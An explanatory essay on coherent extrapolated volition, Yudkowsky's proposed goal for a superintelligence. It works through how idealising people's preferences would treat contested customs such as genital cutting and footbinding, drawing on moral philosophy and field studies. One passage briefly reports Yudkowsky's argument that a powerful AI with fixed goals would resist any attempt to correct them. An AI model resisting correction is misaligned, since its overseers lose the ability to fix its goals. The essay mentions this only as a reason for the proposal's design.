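# How coherent extrapolated volition treats contested moral and cultural practices

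## What is coherent extrapolated volition?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal people should give to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, proposed it in 2004. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had developed further together, to the extent that those improved wishes agree. Philosophers call it idealisation when a theory relies on the attitudes people would have under better conditions instead of their current ones. Yudkowsky applied idealisation to the whole species, including people who hold opposite views about circumcision or eating meat, and it is not obvious what the result should be.

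The proposal rests on a distinction between what people decide and what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is for box A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he were free of that one mistake. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him.

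A helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide how to act on it. The helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose the wrong box so that he chooses more carefully next time. But nobody would dispute what Fred wants here. Extrapolation means working out what a person would want after specified improvements. In Fred's case it is so short that people skip it and just say "Fred wants box B".

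Yudkowsky then poses a harder case. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers, and he is asked what the code of a well-meaning AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and he might end up rejecting much of what his people believe. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he had become. Questions about a society's customs look much more like this case than like the diamond, because learning enough to reconsider the customs he grew up with may change Fred's aims, while learning where a diamond is does not.

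### The formula

For humanity as a whole Yudkowsky offers a definition that he describes as poetic. CEV is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and five more clauses follow. His explanations of the eight come to roughly this:

- If we "knew more", we would lose our mistakes of fact, as Fred does when he learns where the diamond is.
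- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better, so it brings in conclusions that a person would reach with more time or a stronger mind.
- Becoming "more the people we wished we were" means giving less weight to impulses, such as hatred, that we would rather not have.
- "Had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model people influencing one another, since nobody's views develop alone in a padded cell.
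- Where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" the AI has something to go on, and where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made, the AI keeps the options open.
- Wishes that "cohere rather than interfere" are those that agree strongly, with the strength and clarity of each wish counting as well as the number of people who hold it.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets a person's volition draw only on the desires that the person would want it to draw on.
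- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

He adds rough measures of how unpredictable, self-contradictory or hard to explain an extrapolated wish is, under the names spread, muddle and distance.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces a remark in which Yudkowsky explains that extrapolated wishes need not be coherent at all. The word "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts that are. The 2004 essay even allows that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense, in which case the attempt has failed and nobody should force an answer out of it.

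Yudkowsky later restated the idea in plainer terms in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the website Arbital. In this version, the AI does what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It does this only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. He suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The restatement omits the original's condition that people "had grown up farther together". This omission matters for moral customs because people learn customs from one another and often give them up together.

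### A starting procedure

Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure that the AI runs first to find out what humanity would want the AI to be, rather than a list of values. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature or a quite different AI. If people would rather have no such machine, the system shuts itself down. CEV therefore need not ever rule on eating meat or blasphemy, and could instead produce an institution that leaves such matters to people. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would want something like emergency first aid and would want to decide its own future.

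Why not write the values in directly? One of his reasons is that any list would be too short. Picture human motivation as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, with a separate component for each human drive:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + U_3(x) + \dots$$

Ten commandments would at best capture rough versions of the first ten components. The AI would then disregard $U_{11}$ through $U_{245}$ and anything else the list omitted, and might, for instance, sacrifice everyone's liberty to keep everyone safe. Yudkowsky uses the formula to show how much a list leaves out, though he does not think human psychology runs on utility functions. His other reason is that the list could be wrong, and a powerful AI with fixed goals would resist any attempt to correct them.

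In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky also hopes that people who disagree about morality could accept CEV as a procedure. He compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure halfway between, but they could agree to give the AI sound methods of reasoning and let it work out the answer. He concedes that people's extrapolated wishes may well differ in the end.

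The 2004 essay comes with an unusual number of disclaimers. Yudkowsky declared it obsolete in its own text two days after writing it, because he had noticed that he was confusing CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a lasting arrangement for people to live under. He now thought that his rules for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts belonged mainly to the lasting arrangement. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

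The Arbital article on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), to which Yudkowsky was still adding notes in 2023, presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if its makers could align it perfectly, that is, make it pursue exactly the goal they intend. The article firmly warns against trying this with the first advanced AI anyone builds, because CEV is too complicated. Yudkowsky would have the first system carry out some limited task, with CEV as a goal that everyone on the project might accept for the second. More recently, *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, describes CEV as one proposal whose principles people could dispute endlessly. The page treats that dispute as important for a world that knows how to aim a superintelligence, but as a distraction in the present one.

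### Moral growth without moral verdicts

Contested customs matter to CEV because moral change was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for proposing it. He thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and he points out that people still living remember segregated buses. The present may look just as barbaric in a few years, so he wants the extrapolation to run far enough to find the common practice that seems normal and harmless today, as slavery once did, but that people will come to see as a crime against humanity. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. One or two are plainly jokes, but they suit his argument because nobody can reliably tell which suggestions are silly while living in the period they concern.

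Yudkowsky bars the programmers from pursuing that aim directly. They may not, for example, decide that caging chimpanzees is the new slavery and write a ban into the AI. To explain why, he imagines programmers who belong to al-Qaeda and hold its usual views, but are cautious enough to fear that they may be mistaken. Advising them to adopt liberal values would be useless because they would reject it, just as he would reject their advice to follow the Qur'an. The only advice that each side could accept from the other is to distrust one's present self and extrapolate everyone's volition. Yudkowsky concludes that he must take this advice himself.

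He holds to this even for rights he believes in. Asked why CEV has no built-in bill of rights, he replied that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that whatever replaces CEV will contain such a bill, but he will not put one in at the start. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later list of his positions, he applies the same rule to his strong individualism, which he says he is "barred from programming" into an AI. The programmers can still decline to run the system, or appoint a single judge to approve or reject the outcome, but they cannot edit it.

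If the programmers cannot say that the end of slavery was progress, the AI needs another way to tell "growth" from mere change. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposes specifying which kinds of change count, without specifying which values they should lead to. A change of moral view counts if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. He uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, he supposes, they would have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. A criterion for valid changes of mind would have served their descendants better, and the Greeks could have written it down without knowing which values would result.

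The result may therefore appal the people who set the process going. Yudkowsky accepts this and gives the example of Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage. Their disgust would have been a poor test of whether things had gone well. But a procedure that had gone badly wrong would also produce disgust, so an observer cannot tell from disgust alone whether the procedure has worked.

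### Asking what it would conclude

Yudkowsky did not want people to spend their time guessing what CEV would decide. He thought this was enjoyable but useless, because it meant planning for success before solving the technical problem on which survival depended. He therefore announced on SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence, that members who wanted to argue about CEV's output had to donate to the Singularity Institute, which had published his essay. This cost $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity. Pointing out problems with the proposal remained free, but he warned that he would charge anyone who disguised speculation as a problem.

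People speculate anyway about what extrapolation would produce. Habryka, in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), argues that much of what dictators do comes from the need to stay in power, and that most of them would want a world of flourishing people if they were free of that pressure and had time to reflect. Some commenters replied that certain people may want cruelty for its own sake. Both sides relied largely on their impressions of what people are like, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of such speculation.

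There is still a good reason to ask, because we cannot assess a proposal that nobody can apply to a case. Suppose a parent asks how CEV would treat the cutting of children's genitals and hears only that it would do whatever wiser people wanted. The same answer could be given about any practice, so it gives the parent no grounds for accepting or rejecting CEV. The two scientists are in a better position because experiments have a long record of settling questions like theirs and both know what would count as measuring an electron, whereas nobody has ever idealised a population and checked the result.

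Yudkowsky also says he wants the underlying question set up so that approximating its answer is a matter of simple fact. If it is, evidence can bear on it. Applying CEV to a practice can then mean finding out which beliefs support the practice, whether people drop it when they stop holding those beliefs, and which choices in the design of the procedure would change the outcome, rather than predicting a verdict.

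A contested practice here means a custom or institution that some people or cultures endorse and others condemn on moral grounds. Disagreement over such a practice differs from a difference in taste, as in Yudkowsky's example of pizza toppings. Someone who dislikes mushrooms can let others eat them, but someone who thinks a practice is wrong usually objects to anyone doing it, so letting each person choose goes against those who condemn it.

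Slavery is the historical case. People once defended it widely, and hardly anyone does now. This makes it an obvious test for any account of moral growth, but a risky one, because everyone who applies the test already knows which answer they want. The other practices are still contested. The genital cutting of children includes both the cutting of girls and the circumcision of boys. Many people judge the two very differently, but in both the child is often too young to have a view. Punishing blasphemy raises the question of how better knowledge would change a religious conviction, and whether the wish to punish would disappear if the conviction did. Eating animals is so ordinary in most societies that many people who do it have never thought it needed a defence, and CEV extrapolates the wishes of existing humans, not those of the animals.

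## How does it treat one person's present preference about a practice?

The AI has to work out what each person's improved wishes are before it can compare them across humanity. Yudkowsky imagines the AI building a detailed model of each mind and upgrading it in steps. It would add new knowledge, have the modelled person think for a year, and see what opinions that person held after fifty more years of growing up. The AI only predicts these outcomes and does not change the actual person. Yudkowsky expects that many fine details about individuals will not affect the result for humanity.

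### Fred and Steve

The simplest step is to add knowledge, as in the earlier example of Fred's diamond. But people sometimes refuse to learn. Suppose Fred will not consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled in this case, because what he insists on contradicts what he would accept afterwards.

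The AI next considers what the person would want after more and better thought. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a moral example, in which a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The AI must therefore distinguish valid arguments from other things that change people's minds, such as a rotating spiral pattern that disrupts the brain of anyone who looks at it. It judges validity by the standard the person would endorse on reflection, so even this step depends on the person's own values.

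The wish to be a better person is harder to apply, and Yudkowsky explains it with a murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The celestial beings are a myth. Even so, Fred's wish to be free of hatred would survive his learning this, and would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded he would give up the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. (He adds that he would not kill Steve for Fred anyway. He only wants to know whether doing so would count as helping Fred.)

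The verdict depends on Fred's belief about hatred. If Fred thought it noble to hate an enemy, he could go through the same steps and still want Steve dead. The example of the celestial beings also shows that a value can outlast the false belief a person first attached it to.

Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses the idea to motivate extrapolation, with the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. Self-knowledge can also lead people to question their desires. In one of Arbital's examples, a campaigner believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart, until a printout of his emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. The article concedes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts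 of the self should control the others.

The AI also checks whether a desire should count at all. It asks "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it asks what Fred's volition would have it do. A wiser Fred might answer differently, but nobody can define "wiser" by asking him, because they would need the definition to find him. Yudkowsky therefore starts from Fred as he is. The AI works out what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, asks the resulting Fred for a better definition, and repeats the process. Each round takes the extrapolation further from the present Fred, who asked for box A.

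Yudkowsky's three rough measures describe how such an extrapolation can go wrong, and Steve's case can illustrate all of them.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If chance meetings determine whether Fred's hatred fades, the AI may be able to say only that he probably gives up the plan.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would be muddled if he wanted Steve dead for as long as Steve lived, and wanted him back as soon as he died.
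- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred today. It is short if he would readily agree, medium if he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight, and long if he could make no sense of it.

Yudkowsky classes Fred's change of heart as medium distance. He suspects that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would call the distance short and treat Fred's regret about Steve like his regret about the empty box. He also notes that the wish to be better can increase or reduce spread. If someone has not decided what sort of person to become, hundreds of other choices may depend on that decision. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

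### Taking a preference apart

Fred's plan had one cause, but a preference about a custom usually has several, and the steps affect them differently. It therefore helps to divide the preference into parts. The five-part division used here is an aid to analysis, not Yudkowsky's own. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online discussion, describes a simpler division as the basic method of CEV. The AI separates what a person values for its own sake from the person's beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and reruns the decision. For example, someone who wants water and is reaching for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would leave the glass alone.

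Take a mother who wants her young daughter's genitals cut. She believes that cutting keeps girls healthy, that no family will accept an uncut bride, that God commands it, and that it makes a girl one of her people.

| Part of the preference | In the mother's case | What would make it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | Cutting protects health, and God commands it | Finding out that the belief is false |
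| Means to another end | A cut girl can marry, and marriage gives her security | Another way to make her secure |
| Dependence on others | She would stop if other families stopped | Enough other families stopping |
| Identity or loyalty | Cutting makes her daughter one of her people | Another way to belong, or less concern with belonging |
| Terminal remainder | She wants it for its own sake | A change in what she values |

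A terminal preference is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something as a means to an end. A conditional preference holds only while others behave or believe in a certain way. Insofar as the mother prefers cutting because of her concern about marriage, her preference is both instrumental and conditional, because she sees cutting as a means to marriage and it is needed only while other families require it.

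Her belief about health would change most if she knew more. The World Health Organization says that cutting girls has no health benefits and can cause severe bleeding, infection and later complications in childbirth. If she learned this, she would lose a reason for cutting and gain one against it, because she would still care about her daughter's health.

Her religious belief includes the claims that God exists and that God commands cutting. If she is a Muslim, she might learn that the Qur'an does not mention the practice and that Muslim scholars disagree about it, and so give up the second claim but keep her faith. Learning that no God exists would change far more. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah might come to want more similar things if they learned that neither exists. Their example assumes that neither does. If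 her God exists and commands cutting, more knowledge would strengthen her preference.

She may also refuse to consider that she could be wrong. We can then ask about her what Yudkowsky asked about the stubborn Fred: would she be horrified to find that she had cut her daughter for nothing? If she would, her volition on the matter is muddled. If she would have done it anyway, her preference did not depend on the supposed command, and this part of it belongs under loyalty.

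Learning more may not change her view of marriage, because that view may be true. More thought could still change her conclusion. She might see another way to give her daughter a secure life, such as schooling, or think of an agreement among parents that their sons will marry uncut girls.

This depends heavily on whom else the AI extrapolates. If it extrapolates only the mother and not her neighbours, she may still want the cutting, with regret, so that her daughter can marry. If the families who marry one another all grow up farther together, as the CEV formula requires, this reason may disappear for all of them at once. Field studies are relevant to whether real communities behave like this. The extrapolated mother may want a world in which no girl needs to be cut and, as long as she lives in this one, a daughter who can marry. If the AI could bring about the better world, arranging the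 cutting would not help her.

Suppose she then finds, as Fred would, that she dislikes some of her own motives. Perhaps she fears her mother-in-law's contempt, or feels that her daughter should not escape what she went through herself. If she wishes she were braver and less bitter, extrapolating that wish weakens those motives. But if she also wishes she were more faithful to her people, extrapolating that wish strengthens her loyalty and gives her more reason to continue the custom. Cultures differ on what makes someone a better person, so this step could make one mother less inclined to continue the custom and another more inclined.

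When the AI asks which desires she wants counted, the mother might exclude her fear of gossip and insist on her loyalty. But the outcome could depend on whether the AI asks her before or after the other steps of the extrapolation. While still devout, she may refuse to let a version of herself that has lost her faith speak for her, but she may refuse to count the old belief if those steps have already changed her. Yudkowsky does not settle which order to use, though he says he would not object to a procedure that tried a second order if the first produced no coherence.

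Suppose she would still want her daughter cut, for no further reason, after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and examining the causes of her preference. The preference is then terminal, so no fact contradicts it. Because it is also stable under reflection, it remains part of her extrapolated volition. CEV has no step at which the AI deletes a person's wish because it is cruel. Whether the AI would act on her wish depends on everyone else's wishes.

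It is hard to tell how often anything is left over in this way, partly because people are bad at identifying their own reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. A man might mention her smile when the woman he had chosen looked solemn. The mother could just as sincerely name religion when her real reason was fear of her neighbours, or say that she wants the cutting for its own sake because the original reason no longer occurs to her. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by letting the AI read Fred's mind, which no interviewer can do.

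Her preferences may also be circular. She might prefer cutting to a symbolic ceremony, which strikes her as a sham, and the ceremony to doing nothing, but prefer doing nothing to cutting when those are the only options and she thinks of the pain. Arbital discusses the same pattern in pizza toppings and suggests offering the person all three options at once, finding out which they would enjoy most, or leaving the choice to them. It also suggests predicting what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, and returning to the simpler methods if the answer varied wildly with how this was explained. These methods are sensible for pizza, but a mother deciding about cutting is choosing for someone else, so leaving the choice to her is harder to justify.

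### What Brandt, Railton and Rawls would ask

Philosophers tested preferences in similar ways well before CEV. Arbital lists reflective equilibrium and Railton's ideal-adviser theory among CEV's closest antecedents, and Muehlhauser and Helm group it with Brandt's theory. The tests differ in what may change a person's mind and in which version of the person makes the final judgment.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly pictures the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He applies this test to intrinsic desires, which are desires for things in themselves. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt allows nothing except this exposure to information to influence the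 outcome. He rules out the prestige of a therapist, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

In therapy, the mother would therefore go over what cutting does to a girl's body and life, and nobody could tell her that it is cruel or that a famous imam opposes it. Brandt is mainly testing any preference for cutting that she holds for its own sake, or any disgust at uncut bodies that she learned as a small child, rather than her support for cutting as a means to something else. He concedes that some desires resist all such treatment because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these count as rational.

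Sennett thinks this concession is a serious mistake. By the same rule, an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends has a rational desire to drink if no amount of information would change it. Sennett suggests three categories instead of two: irrational desires, which information would change; rational desires, which it would create or strengthen; and non-rational desires, which it would not affect. The mother's disgust would then be non-rational, which seems a fairer description. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* also objects that cognitive psychotherapy distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones and has little to do with reason. CEV has more ways to change the mother's desire than Brandt does, because it also extrapolates moral argument, her wish to be different and her dealings with other people. But if none of these would change it, CEV keeps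 the desire too.

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, tests what is good for a person by asking what an improved version of that person would advise. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he calls the person A and the improved version A+. A+ has full information about A's mind and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no failures in reasoning about means. The test is what A+ would want A to want if he were about to be in A's actual position, not what A+ wants for himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton chose this form to avoid a problem with such theories, which is that improving people can remove the needs in question. For example, a woman may badly need a leaflet on childbirth that a fully informed version of her would have no use for.

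This matters for the mother's worry about marriage. Her adviser has no illusions about cutting, but knows that the actual mother still lives in a village where uncut girls stay single. The adviser might tell her to leave, to pretend that the cutting has been done, or, reluctantly, to go through with it. Railton's theory is about a person's own non-moral good, so this advice would not make the cutting right, and the daughter's interests count only as far as the adviser would want the mother to care about them. Yudkowsky's formula can be read either way. "Our wish if we knew more" sounds like a question about what the improved person wants, but the aim of helping the actual Fred fits Railton's question better. In the mother's case, the two questions could have opposite answers.

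John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) starts from moral judgments, which Brandt tried to keep out. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the method. A person begins with considered judgments and looks for principles that explain them. Considered judgments are those made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a selfish motive. If a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either one. Norman Daniels widened the method in 1979 by adding background theories, for instance about psychology or how societies work. These theories should have support independent of the moral judgments in question. A person reaches wide reflective equilibrium when judgments, principles and background theories support one another, though new experience can upset this balance.

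The mother might hold that cutting her daughter is right, that nobody may hurt a child for nothing, and that parents may cause a child pain only for the child's own good. Medical findings about cutting now make these beliefs hard to hold together. She could give up the judgment that cutting is right, or she could change the principle about parents so that they may also cause pain to make a child a full member of the community, which would still permit the practice. No element has priority over the others, so the method does not determine in advance which she should revise.

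This is why Brandt and others objected that reflective equilibrium may only make the prejudices people start with more coherent. As Brophy reports, its defenders reply that the initial filter removes some of these prejudices, and that independent evidence can overturn even strong intuitions. That reply is good where the mother's judgment rests on a claim about health, but weaker where it rests on loyalty, because medical evidence can't show how much belonging is worth. CEV shares this problem, though her loyalty might still change through her wish to be a better person or through growing up farther with others.

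### When people want what they can get

Suppose the mother, who went through the cutting herself, says she is glad of it and that it made her a respected woman. An adaptive preference is one that someone has formed or lowered to fit restricted options, and some philosophers think we should give such preferences less weight. If they are right, CEV might have reason to discount her endorsement of a practice that restricts her.

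In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's opinion forms without his noticing, to spare him frustration, and Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less. He also distinguishes this kind of adaptation from learning. We expect a woman who has tried two ways of life and settled on one to keep her preference while both remain open to her, but a woman who prefers her present life only because she has no other may change her preference once she has a choice.

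Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, is more concerned with what the preference is for. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than the men, with no prospect of promotion, and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction cannot be the final test of whether they have what they are owed. She lists central capabilities that every person should have, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment. On her view, we can criticise an arrangement that denies a woman these capabilities even if she does not complain.

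CEV cannot simply adopt that list, because Yudkowsky bars the programmers from writing in their own values, however good. His essay also has no separate rule for adaptive preferences. The AI could discount the mother's endorsement only if she would withdraw it herself after extrapolation. Elster's test fits this approach, but it requires more than information. A woman may know that women elsewhere live differently and still be unable to imagine wanting their lives. The AI would have to model how she would feel after years with those options open to her. "Knew more" does not clearly cover that, though fifty years of growing up might. Brandt's test would discount fewer preferences, since it treats a preference as rational if she learned it too early and too firmly to lose it.

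Many people find any such discounting disrespectful, as when a woman says what she wants and somebody better educated replies that she only thinks so because of her upbringing. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), objects to picturing women in other cultures as dupes of patriarchy. The veiled women she describes in Old Delhi know what they lose and gain by veiling, and they bargain within narrow limits, as people do elsewhere. Yudkowsky himself gives the objection some support, saying that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

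Serene Khader, an American philosopher, defends the idea of adaptive preferences against this charge in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She reserves the term for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions unfavourable to it, and that the person would probably give up under better conditions. Calling a woman's preference adaptive does not imply that she is incapable of running her life. She may choose well in most matters and may be making a reasonable compromise in this one. If she accepts cutting because marriage depends on it, she may value the marriage and accept the injury for its sake. In that case, changing her options matters more than changing her mind. Khader also holds that outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference should treat this as a reason to deliberate with the woman about what is going on, not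 as permission to overrule her.

That answers much of the objection as it applies to development workers, but it fits CEV less well. Khader relies on a conception of flourishing, and CEV has only the woman's own extrapolated view of flourishing. Khader also wants people to talk to the woman, who can correct their mistakes about her, whereas the AI predicts how such a conversation would end.

Yudkowsky thinks machines need different precautions from humans. He says humans should not extrapolate one another very far because they do it unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If those are the only reasons for restraint, a sufficiently accurate and well-designed AI would not need it. But a woman may also object that she should be the one to say what she wants, and a more accurate prediction would not resolve that objection. CEV could still respect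 her objection if the extrapolated wish was that someone should ask her.

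## Do people's views of a practice change when they learn and deliberate?

No one has extrapolated a person's volition, so the nearest evidence about CEV comes from real people who learned something, heard an argument or discussed a custom with others. Researchers have studied such people's views on genital cutting, eating meat, abortion and women's employment. These studies are most useful when they show which part of a preference changed. For example, a mother who no longer wants her daughter cut may have changed her mind about cutting, or only about what her neighbours will do.

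### Customs people keep because others keep them

For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, bending the toes under the sole with tight bandages until the girls could barely walk. The custom then mostly ended within a single generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) attributes both its persistence and its sudden end to the marriage market. Parents believed that nobody would marry a daughter with natural feet, so even those who disliked the custom did not dare abandon it alone. Mackie argues that infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, in which the cutter sews the wound almost shut, persists for the same reason.

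Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, state the idea as a simple game before they test it. A successful marriage is worth $b$ to a family, and cutting a daughter costs the family $c$, which is less than $b$. Two families can arrange a marriage only if both cut or neither does. If a proportion $p$ of families cut, and families meet at random, the average payoffs are:

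$$\text{cutting: } pb - c \qquad\qquad \text{not cutting: } (1-p)b$$

The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{b+c}{2b}$$

Suppose marriage is worth 10 to a family and cutting subtracts 2, so that cutting and not cutting leave a family equally well off when 60% of families cut. If everyone in a village cuts, each family gets 8, and a family that stops alone gets nothing. But if slightly more than 40% of families stop together, the others do better by joining them, and soon nobody cuts. Every family then gets 10, though their values haven't changed.

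Mackie thinks Chinese reformers found a way to get families to stop footbinding at the same time. Members of their societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so each new member also made more husbands available to women with unbound feet. Missionaries founded the first society in 1874, and a Chinese one founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of binding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

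For genital cutting, Mackie relies partly on a 1980 survey of 70 female and 40 male university students in Somalia. About 60% of each sex wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% of the women and half the men intended to have their daughters cut. If they meant both answers, their preference for cutting was conditional in the way the game describes. But the sample was small and far better educated than most Somalis, and some students may have had other reasons for going along with a custom they disliked.

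The anthropologist Hill Gates offers another reading of the Chinese history. She surveyed women about footbinding and found that almost none remembered hearing propaganda against it. She thinks the practice declined because factories undercut the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replies that the societies could have influenced the countryside indirectly, and that her economic account complements his. He may be right, but the sudden end his theory predicts does not prove it, since no comparable region went without both the societies and the factories.

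Efferson and colleagues tested the theory in Sudan and published the results in *Science* in 2015. If families are all trying to match one another, nearly everyone in a community should cut their daughters or nearly no one should. The researchers estimated the cutting rate in 45 communities in the state of Gezira, among some 2,300 girls starting primary school. Girls there have henna put on their feet when they are cut, usually in or before the summer they start school, so photographers looked for traces of it on their toenails. Doctors also asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for cut. The researchers did not rely on parents, who might give the answer they thought an official wanted.

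One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that did not. Families who cut their daughters lived next door to families who did not. The researchers tested whether each community might contain two separate marriage pools with opposite norms. They used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link drawings of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or unpleasant words. Two such pools should produce two clusters of scores, but the scores of 2,260 adults formed one cluster, centred close to neutral.

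This is strong evidence against the simple game, at least in Gezira. A community halfway through abandoning cutting would also have an intermediate rate, but the game implies that abandonment is quick, so it would be odd to catch nearly all 45 communities in the middle of it. Efferson and colleagues add that they have not shown marriage to be irrelevant. In every community, some families said they would refuse a match over cutting, while others said they would not. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr later showed in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020) that if families differ enough in how much they value cutting, a few can give it up without the rest following, even when everybody cares what other people do.

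So the mother in the earlier example may have neighbours whose reasons differ from hers. If she has her daughter cut only so that the daughter can marry, a public pledge by other families might let her stop, but a neighbour who thinks God requires cutting has no reason to care how many others have signed. Vogt made a similar point to the University of Zurich, warning that public declarations may simply attract families who were already inclined to stop. When applying CEV, we therefore can't assume that people would abandon a custom if they "had grown up farther together" merely because the custom is widespread.

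### When people are wrong about one another

A preference that depends on other people also depends on beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be false. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew about half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the researchers offered a prize for the best guess of how many others in the room had agreed, about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

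The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. 23% of the men who had not seen the figure chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the figure. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who had seen the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of them ended up in such jobs, and it lost 24% of the men before the follow-up.

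Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether the men were just giving the modern answer in a national survey of about 1,500 men, using a method that conceals each person's answer. Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and the researchers compare the totals for lists with and without the sensitive statement. Support was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. Men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives had much larger misperceptions than those who often did.

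A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered around 300 female job-seekers a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who received no information, 18% chose the malls. Telling women about the national result raised the share by 15 percentage points.

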